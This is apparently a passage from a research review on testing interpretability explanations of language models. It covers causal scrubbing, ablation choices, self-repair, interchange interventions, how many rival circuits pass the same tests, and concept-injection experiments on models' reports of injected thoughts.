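| For queries, three first-layer heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The previous-token head behaves differently around certain words and punctuation | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

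The standard account correctly identified some important parts but left out most of what the induction heads contributed. Testing everything at once showed this much more clearly than testing the values alone would have. The researchers also reached 91% by leaving several first-layer heads intact, but that version explained less because it let those heads do anything they normally do.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, later regretted thinking he knew how to interpret such scores. An account with a middling score might be mostly right or basically wrong. He also concluded that the project's main contribution was its negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. But in the same discussion below Redwood Research's post, a researcher reported that an account of modular arithmetic in a toy model held up quite well.

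### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Causal scrubbing uses resampling ablation, which replaces a component's activation with the one it produces on another input. Redwood Research argues that replacing an activation with zero or an average tests the wrong claim. Researchers who call a component irrelevant usually mean that it carries no information needed for the task, not that the model would work equally well without it. Resampling keeps the component's activations within their usual range but breaks their connection to the current input.

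The choice of replacement value can greatly change the result. Suppose a model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 5 points, of which a proposed circuit provides 3 and the other components provide 2 on every input. Setting the other components to zero leaves 3 points, so the circuit scores 60%, while setting them to their average leaves all 5, so it scores 100%. Zeroing tests whether the circuit can do the job alone, and averaging tests whether the other components contribute anything specific to the input.

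Now suppose the others' contribution varies from 0 to 4 for reasons unrelated to the answer. Replacing that contribution with its average removes this noise, which resampling would keep, and could make the model look more reliable than it is.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that apparently minor changes to the ablation could greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. They concluded that published scores partly reflect the researchers' methods. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed formal statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Circuits built into models by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained models met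 them to varying degrees.

Asiaee more recently proposed stating the distributions of inputs and interventions in advance, which gives a score a definite meaning. But two teams could still choose different distributions and get different scores for the same circuit. Someone comparing rival circuits should therefore test them all with the same ablation, then check whether the ranking changes under a different one.

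### Self-repair

Ablation can also underestimate a component's importance if other components compensate for its loss. Chan and colleagues imagine a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 instead when M2 is switched off. Setting M2 to zero would activate M3, so M2 would appear to do nothing. Resampling M2 would instead give the model plausible but wrong information, so its performance would fall.

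Real language models have backups too. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues found some in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". When they removed the heads that normally copied the name, other heads did much of the copying instead. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found that a range of models compensate for removed components, though imperfectly and noisily. Part of this compensation came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Removing a component can shrink the stream, and rescaling then amplifies what remains.

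Researchers can separate a component's own effect from the compensation by later components if they hold those later components at their normal values. If removing a head lowers performance by 2 points when the later components are frozen but by only 0.5 points when they can change, the later components have compensated for 1.5 points. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't refute an explanation that gives the head an important role.

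### Comparing the model with the algorithm

Zero, mean and resampling ablation are better at showing whether a model uses some information than at showing how. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific test, the interchange intervention. Researchers patch an activation from a source input into the model's run on a base input, make the matching change in the proposed algorithm, then check whether the model and the algorithm give the same output.

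In one example, a network receives two pairs of shapes and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For pentagon–pentagon and triangle–square, it answers no because only the first pair matches. If researchers replace the result of the first check with the result from a source input whose first pair is mismatched, the algorithm treats both pairs as mismatched and answers yes. A network that implements this algorithm should also answer yes when researchers replace the activations of the corresponding neurons with those from the source input.

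Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions for which network and algorithm give the same output:

accuracy = number of matching outputs / number of interventions

With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so replacing both checks allows 81³, or 531,441, combinations of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that matches the algorithm on every intervention. If the base and source were always the same input, the score would measure only ordinary behaviour.

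This kind of test could help assess explanations of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. For example, researchers could run Haiku on 36 + 59 but replace the activations of its ones-digit step with those from another sum.

| Source of the ones-digit step | Answer if Haiku carries | Answer if it uses separate routes |
|---|---|---|
| 37 + 58 | 95 | 95 |
| 31 + 54 | 85 | 95 |
| 31 + 52 | 83 | 93 |

If Haiku answered 95, 95 and 93, the account of separate routes would score 100% and the carrying account 33%.

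Causal scrubbing would be less informative here. The carrying account permits only the first swap, because carrying requires the full sum of the ones digits. The separate-routes account permits the first two, because it requires only the last digit of that sum. Neither permits the third, which would change the answer under both accounts. If Haiku used separate routes, all the permitted swaps would leave its answer at 95, and the false carrying account would pass this part of the test. If Haiku carried, the second swap would change its answer and show that the separate-routes account is false. Causal scrubbing penalises an account for leaving out information that the model uses, but not for including information that it doesn't use.

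The reason, according to Geiger and colleagues, is that causal scrubbing uses the proposed algorithm only to choose inputs and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. A reader suggested to Redwood Research that researchers could also make swaps that should change the model's behaviour. A team member replied that this might be a good idea, but that such a swap could put the model in an unfamiliar state and make a correct account fail.

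### False accounts that pass

Causal scrubbing is most reliable at rejecting explanations that omit information the model needs, as the standard explanation of induction did. It detects such omissions best when the missing information has a large effect and varies independently of the information included. Interchange interventions can also reject a wrong algorithm, if researchers choose swaps where the algorithm's predicted output differs from the model's actual output.

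A vague account passes causal scrubbing easily. Saying that the whole bracket model "computes whether the string is valid" recovers 100% of the performance, because this account permits swaps only between strings with the same answer. An account with three internal steps and an account with one can describe the same relation between inputs and outputs, and Chan and colleagues offer no rule for how much credit the more specific account should get for its greater risk of failing. Accounts that name different features also pass together if those features always coincide in the data, like being a doctor and being male in Lee and colleagues' translation example.

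Errors can also cancel. Suppose an induction head adds 10 points to the right answer's score, another head subtracts 3, and the remaining components add 3. An account that mentions only the induction head predicts the correct total of 10, even though it leaves out the other head and the remaining components.

More subtly, scrubbing can make a model perform better than it should by reducing noise. If a model makes a random error *e* twice, the combined error is 2*e*, with a variance of 4σ², where σ² is the variance of *e*. If scrubbing takes the two errors from different inputs, they partly cancel and the variance falls to 2σ². Something similar happened with the bracket model, where splitting an activation into two separately sampled parts raised the score from 77% to 81%, and splitting it further raised it to 84%. Chan and colleagues concluded that the improvement wasn't legitimate.

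The most extreme example is a guessing game that a model can't solve. In easy rounds, it earns 2 points for a correct guess of 0 or 1 and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses. In hard rounds, it would earn 10 or lose 20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores nothing. It averages 0.25 points overall. The false hypothesis being tested is that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Under this hypothesis, scrubbing replaces half the hard rounds with easy ones in which the model happened to guess the answer that the hard round needs. The average rises to about 2.6 points because the choice of swaps supplies correct answers that the model doesn't know.

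A careful researcher would notice a score far above the original, but a smaller surplus could hide a fault elsewhere. Chan and colleagues therefore propose an adversary who adds details to a hypothesis and looks for any that substantially change its score. This would expose the cancelling heads, because including only the one that subtracts 3 would lower the predicted total. But they had no way to combine two hypotheses that divide the model's computation into incompatible parts, which is a serious gap for comparing rival explanations.

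### Dormant pathways

A dispute about patching directions also centers on the choice of parts. A concept may correspond to a direction in a model's activations, so researchers sometimes copy only the part of an activation along that direction. Distributed alignment search finds suitable directions by training them so that the network responds to interchange interventions as the proposed algorithm does.

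Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can work by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use. This can happen in a small network that computes three hidden numbers from an input *x*: *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*. Its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x* because *h*₂ is always zero. Only *h*₃ carries the input to the output, since the output doesn't use *h*₁.

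Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Researchers copy the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ from the source and leave the difference *h*₁ − *h*₂ and *h*₃ unchanged. The sum is now 5 and the difference is still 1, so *h*₁ = 3 and *h*₂ = 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the sum carried the input, but the patch worked by giving *h*₂ a value it never has in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in two language tasks: completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, and recalling facts. They also found a direction that seemed genuine, where earlier circuit analysis had given independent reasons to expect one. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion would also exclude intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated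 their directions.

The small network shows why the question is hard to settle. Its output can also be written as (*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₁ − *h*₂) + *h*₃. In this version, the sum and the difference both carry *x* and their effects cancel, so no pathway is dormant.

Causal scrubbing doesn't settle which account is right either, because both score 100%. On one account, only the sum matters, so scrubbing keeps the sum at *x* and takes the difference and *h*₃ from a shared random input *r*. The output is *x* − *r* + *r* = *x*. On the rival account, only *h*₃ matters, so scrubbing keeps *h*₃ at *x* and takes the sum and difference from the random input. The output is 2 × 0 + *x* = *x*.

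If researchers used a different random input for each irrelevant part, the first account would fail. The second would still pass if they treated *h*₁ and *h*₂ as the parts, but not if they treated the sum and the difference as the parts. Chan and colleagues recognise that rewriting a network in this way changes which activations the method samples together.

A further patch rules out the account based on the sum. If researchers copy both *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the source, the sum becomes 5, so this account predicts an output of 5. But *h*₂ stays at zero and the output stays at 1, as the account based on *h*₃ predicts. An account in which the sum and the difference cancel would also predict 1. No intervention can distinguish that account from a complete account in terms of *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, because they are the same formula written in two ways.

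## How many different circuits pass the same tests

A set of tests has identifiability if only one explanation can pass it. The false explanations that pass causal scrubbing suggest that the usual tests lack this property, but a few invented examples can't show how common the problem is. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common it is by training networks small enough to be searched exhaustively for explanations.

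### Counting the explanations of a small network

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In one search, Méloux and colleagues started with circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

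Another search started with algorithms, in this case two formulas for XOR, and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate results. It found 159 mappings with a perfect score on interchange interventions, including some for each formula.

A list of 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network shows how the readings can differ. Four of them differ only in how the output neuron uses the two neurons before it, here called P and Q.

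| Reading of the output neuron | P = 1, Q = 0 | P = 0, Q = 1 | P = 0, Q = 0 | P = 1, Q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q and not P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q or not P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In ordinary runs P and Q always take opposite values, so only the first two columns of results occur, and all four readings get them right. The other two columns need a patch that takes P from one input and Q from another. Each reading makes a different pair of predictions for those two patches, so at most one reading could survive both. All four passed because the test for readings used only ordinary runs. (P and Q are really continuous numbers, so the result might also depend on which inputs supplied them, in which case none of the four is quite right.)

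### Network size, extra tasks and simplicity

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The true number of circuit readings is higher, because in this experiment Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

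They also trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly between one gate and four, but additional gates made no significant difference. Having to compute more with the same neurons seems to leave less room for alternative explanations. The problem remained with realistic data. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

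Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and they question whether one extra node is a good enough reason to dismiss an entirely different account. The four readings above show part of the difficulty, since they all use the same circuit. "Q" is a shorter formula than "not P" only because of a convention about which activations to label 1. If researchers swapped the labels on P, the two formulas would be equally short.

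### Unrestricted mappings

Researchers who search for an algorithm inside a network also have to decide how the algorithm's variables may correspond to the network's activations. They usually allow only linear maps, in which each variable lies along particular directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that solves it if the maps are not limited in this way. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.

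A sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and choose activations that make the network produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They trained flexible maps on language models with random weights. These models can't correctly complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, but the maps still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after the model was fully trained.

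The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Still, a high interchange score means little unless the map is restricted, and researchers usually restrict it by assuming that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are not stored linearly.

### One language model, thousands of analyses

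GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, too many to try every circuit, so researchers use search methods, which have many settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether competent analysts who chose different settings would reach the same conclusion about how the model completes the Mary and John sentences.

The study varied seven choices in the method, including the search objective, the type of ablation and the measure of faithfulness. Every option came from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers contributed most and how many components took part.

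The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, attributed the computation to many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. Two circuits shared a median of only 4% of the connections present in either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains such variation by treating a circuit as a product of both the model and the procedure used to estimate it.

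When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. The searches therefore find something about the model, although two analysts with circuits of the same size would still often disagree. Without matching for size, random circuits looked more consistent than discovered ones, with different statements in 67.7% of pairs, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and so always yields the same statement.

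The 73.2% figure better reflects how much analysts' conclusions vary than how many good rival circuits exist. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of examples, which is close to guessing if "right" means preferring the correct name to the other one. At 5,000 connections and above, every circuit produced the same statement.

### Many circuits, one mechanism

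Two different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and must continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture, and extracted 75 circuits from five open language models in the Pythia family.

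Circuits for different bands overlapped only partly, with the average overlap ranging from 76% in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. But several tests suggested that the models copied rare and common words in the same way.

- In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- Connections that appeared for only one band helped with the other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own.
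- Researchers could swap activations between inputs from different bands at the final position. The model then gave the answer belonging to the source input at least 94% of the time, again in all but the smallest model.

The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these, ablation had already confirmed that the rules used different components, and the method found differences in both structure and function.

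Mahale's results appear to conflict with this. If different circuits carried out the same computation, they should succeed and fail on the same examples. Mahale's circuits agreed about 60% of the time, but chance would produce almost all of that agreement given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

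Makou and colleagues report 78% to 93% agreement between circuits in the four larger models, but circuits this accurate would agree about that often even if their errors were unrelated. Their circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96% across these models. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of examples. At 96% accuracy, they would agree on 92%. The reported agreement is therefore no evidence that the circuits fail on the same examples, and evidence for a single mechanism has to come from the other tests.

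Makou and colleagues mostly kept the search method and its settings fixed and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method and the settings. Makou and colleagues' circuits for the larger models all kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, while many of Mahale's performed poorly. GPT-2 small may have one mechanism for the task, and different settings may recover different fragments of it. Researchers could test this by collecting the connections that most of Mahale's accurate circuits share and checking whether those are enough to do the task.

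### Little overlap but a common core

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched GPT-2 for different circuits by penalising each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. For the Mary and John task, they found two circuits that each scored 100% when all connections outside the circuit were set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

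When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. This casts doubt on their conclusion that several distinct mechanisms for the task are active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. If each circuit could do the task independently, removing one should leave the other working.

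A small set of shared connections could explain this. Chen and colleagues intersected the circuits they had found and got a set of 11 connections that scored over 90% on its own. Three of these alone scored 86.7%. When they banned those three from the search, they could no longer find a circuit that did the whole task well. So the circuits may share only a few connections but all depend on them.

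Even this core is not strictly necessary. When they split the task by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each half that used none of the three connections. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. If the three simply formed a chain, removing any one of them should have been enough to cause the drop.

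### Zeroing neurons and replacing their values

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons for their effect on a model's answer and tested all 4,096 subsets of them.

One experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and questions with two capitals as possible answers. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations typically varied by only 0.12 between questions, compared with a usual size of 2.53.

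Zero ablation and resampling therefore support different conclusions about the same neurons. The model's answer depends on a steady signal from them, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital. Someone who used only zero ablation, with random neurons as a control, could easily have concluded that the neurons store the answer.

In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three slightly larger models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar. When Yavuz patched 12 neurons with activations from a question about who the main character is, the models preferred Simba instead. Patches of this kind changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did. Patching the selected neurons had a similar effect when Yavuz rephrased the question, but little effect on other questions.

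In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between these two groups after seeing some of the data.

Interfering with either subset was enough to change the answer, so the subsets are not redundant. If one were a spare for the other, disabling either alone would have left the answer unchanged. The neurons' effects roughly add up. If the right answer leads by 2.5 points and patching each neuron removes 1 point, patching any three will change the answer, and a group of 12 can be divided into four such sets.

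### Redundancy, redescription and rivalry

Two accounts that pass the same tests may describe different copies of a mechanism, or the same mechanism in different words. They conflict only if neither of these is the case.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term overdetermination for cases where several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour alone. Researchers can detect it by disabling the parts separately and then together, as in the experiments on the mouse's motor region. Explanations that describe different mechanisms can all be true, unless one is presented as describing the only mechanism. Preferring the smallest circuit would be harmful here because it would discard a part that the model really has. The paper recommends more targeted interventions for overdetermination, and restricting the allowed explanations when too many fit the same data.

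Two of the formulas that passed for the XOR network can describe the same mechanism. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both are", and the other is "it is not true that either both inputs are 1 or neither is". Both can use the same two neurons, and they differ only in whether a high activation counts as 1 or 0. Counting them as separate explanations makes the network look more ambiguous than it is.

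*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if any model that implements one also implements the other. The two XOR formulas are equivalent by this criterion because relabeling the neurons in a network that uses one formula gives the other. Carrying digits and using separate routes are not equivalent explanations of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, because a network built to carry has no independent route for the last digit.

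Sun and Toneva turned the criterion into a test that compares the internal representations of two models and many altered versions of them. They tried it on six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sorted the list and two counted. On a scale where 1 means the test can't distinguish the models, pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the Mary and John task, GPT-2 models averaged 0.13 with Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

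However, the test compares whole models, so it can't be used directly to compare two explanations of the same model. It also counts two representations as alike if a linear transformation turns one into the other, which again raises the question of whether networks store information linearly.

Explanations are true rivals when they differ on what depends on what. "Not P" and "Q" are true rivals, and so are the two accounts of Qwen's 12 neurons, one in which they store a capital and one in which they supply a steady signal. In both examples an easy intervention would distinguish the rivals, and Yavuz performed it for Qwen.

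### Rivals that no experiment could separate

Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that some rival explanations are like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. For a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, the Lagrangian formulation uses the weight's position *x*, its velocity *v*, and the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, ½*mv*² − ½*kx*². The Hamiltonian formulation uses position, momentum *p*, and the total energy, *p*²/2*m* + ½*kx*². Both lead to the same law of motion, in which mass times acceleration equals −*kx*.

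Philosophers call underdetermination between competing theories contrastive. It may be permanent, as in van Fraassen's example of Newtonian mechanics with the universe either at rest or moving at a constant speed. No experiment within the theory could detect the difference. Lawrence Sklar called underdetermination transient when the theories are equally consistent with the evidence available so far, but might not be with later evidence. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that apparent equivalence often depends on current instruments and background knowledge, so it may not last.

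Neural networks should have fewer permanent cases than physics does, because researchers can set every activation to any value and read every result. If two accounts say precisely which activations each step uses, researchers can test any setting where their predictions differ. Two such accounts that agree about every setting describe the same dependencies, so they are much more like the two XOR formulas than like true rivals. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations may not be true rivals either, since physicists can usually translate one into the other, and philosophers disagree about whether they are one theory or two.

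Some disagreements could remain that no intervention on the finished network would settle, such as whether to call a neuron's activity "not both" or "both". More often, the problem will be practical, because a language model has too many combinations of activations to test, and the decisive one may never occur in normal use. For example, P and Q are never both 1 unless someone patches them. Someone defending a refuted reading could say it was meant to cover only ordinary runs, but they would then have to give up any claim about which neuron the output depends on.

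The philosopher Kyle Stanford worries that scientists repeatedly fail to think of theories that would fit their evidence just as well. Méloux and colleagues could list 56 formulas for XOR because their network was tiny. Nobody has such a list of the ways a language model might add, so eliminating one of two known accounts does not prove the other.

### What self-reports could add

In the networks that learned several gates at once, there were fewer rival explanations when the same neurons had to produce more outputs. A self-report is another output for an explanation to predict, so it could also reduce the number of rivals, but only if it depends on the parts of the model that the explanations disagree about.

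When a model has redundant parts, its reports might reveal that the parts are not exact duplicates. Suppose two groups of neurons each carry the name Simba, and either is enough for the model to answer the question about Scar. If disabling one group didn't change the answer but stopped the model from mentioning Simba in its explanation, the explanation would depend on that group more than the answer does. This would be a new fact about the model, but neither group would be the only mechanism behind the answer.

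A model's reports can't help us choose between two descriptions of the same mechanism. Both descriptions imply the same activations and effects, so any theory of how the model produces its reports works equally well with either. If an XOR network could talk and said that it checks for "not both", that would only be evidence about which words it uses to describe its mechanism.

A report helps decide between true rivals if they predict different words after an intervention. To make that prediction, each rival also needs a theory of how the model reports on itself, which creates more combinations to test. If Haiku still said that it had carried the 1 after an intervention that left it nothing to carry, that would be evidence against the idea that it describes its own steps. Both explanations of how it adds, carrying and separate routes, would remain possible when combined with the theory that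 Haiku recites the school method. Its numerical answer after the same intervention would be much more informative about how it adds.

Reports also could not resolve the disagreements that come from analysts' settings. Mahale's 7,561 circuits all came from one unaltered model, and any report the model gave would be the same whichever settings an analyst had chosen. The report could count against some of the circuits only if the circuits predicted different reports, and a circuit for choosing between Mary and John doesn't predict how a model would explain the choice.

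## Rival explanations of how models report injected concepts

Explanations of how models report injected concepts have to predict what the models say, because the reports are the behaviour to be explained. Concept injection is therefore the clearest case so far of researchers using a model's statements about itself to choose between explanations.

### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey began by making a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words. For "bread", this meant giving the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recording the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Subtracting the average recording for other words removed what the prompts had in common:

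*v*(bread) = *h*(bread) − average of *h*(other words)

Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. In the next message, he asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, he multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream from just before this question until the end of the reply.

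A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect something before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written an odd word could infer the injection from its own text. In one failure, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, called its mental state "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. It made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection, although that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The model usually didn't report weak injections, and strong ones took over its reply. After a strong injection of "vegetables", for instance, it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

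In a successful report, the model says that something was injected (detection) and names the concept (identification). Identification is the weaker evidence, because adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this causal bypassing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that detection is harder to explain this way, because the concept of bread has no direct connection to the concept of an injection.

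### Five accounts and their predictions

- Yes-push: injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.
- Anomaly detection: the model registers that something is unusual, but not whether the cause lies in its input or in a change to its activations.
- Blind detection: the model registers an injection but has no information about the concept. Any name it gives is a default guess or a word that the steering has made more likely.
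- Concept reading: the model retrieves the particular concept from its activations and uses it to answer the question.
- Self-monitoring: the model represents its own state as a state, for example as "a thought about bread that doesn't belong here", and bases its report on that.

Some of these accounts are compatible. For instance, blind detection needs some kind of detector, which could be an anomaly detector. The self-monitoring account makes few predictions of its own, because Lindsey allows that a model might represent only that a thought was unusual.

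| Test | Yes-push | Anomaly detection | Blind detection | Concept reading | Self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question whose answer is "no" | More "yes" | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Finding the altered sentence among ten | Chance | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance |
| Strange prompt, no injection | No effect | False claims of injection | Depends on the detector | False claims possible | Few false claims, if it tracks the source |
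| Wrong guesses about the concept | No prediction | No prediction | Default words | Often related words | No prediction |
| Choosing the concept from a list after steering ends | Chance | Chance | Chance | Above chance | No prediction |
| Asking for any word, not the injected one | No prediction | No prediction | Concept appears as often | Concept appears less often | No prediction |

### Tests of the yes-push

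Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no", and it did not answer "yes" more often. Another version of the prompt let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention a concept such as bread without claiming an injection, which removed a possible reason for false claims. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

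Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, failed the first of these controls. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured how far injection shifted its answers from "no" towards "yes", using the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A strong injection at the first layer moved the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

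Without this control, the model would have seemed to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy. That figure is calculated after correcting for the model's normal preference for "no" (3.96). A shift of 3.19 is smaller than that preference, so on average the model would still have answered "no".

Yet the same model did have information about the injection. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model identified which one up to 88% of the time. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. A general push towards answering "yes" can't explain these results, because it wouldn't favour one sentence over another. The model could do both tasks only when the injection was in an early layer.

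In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by allowing the answer "none". They injected a concept at one of ten tokens in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models found the right token on 44% to 66% of trials, and correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. These rates somewhat overstate how well the models do on concepts in general, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

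With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing a position, so the models weren't responding merely to the size of the change. They could still be detecting anomalies, because a random direction may have little effect on later layers and leave nothing unusual to detect. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors only when they were as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then in 9 of 100 trials.

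### A push that depends on the prompt

Even if an injection doesn't push a model towards "yes" on every question, it may still do so on questions that resemble the one about injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested for this in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen detected the injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model falsely claimed an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

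A further test kept the format of the prompt but changed its subject. At one setting, Qwen under injection claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, a claim it always rejected without injection. Injection therefore makes Qwen more willing to accept strange claims in this format. But at the same layers, Qwen reported an injected thought more often than it accepted any of these claims.

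In another control, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, whose conversation Qwen could read. For many injection layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself, even though only Qwen had received an injection. For some early layers, it said yes much more often about itself. In an earlier version of the paper, they took this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state and wasn't inferring an injection from the conversation.

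They later lost confidence in that reading, because the prompt about the other model was also much longer. When they asked about Qwen itself in an equally long prompt, Qwen's detection rate in those layers was also low. With a short prompt about another model, claims of injection became far more common, though often still less common than claims about Qwen itself. The length of the prompt therefore seems to have produced much of the original effect.

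### Why models guess "apple"

Qwen and Llama detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concepts. Correct identification peaked at 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong answers were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

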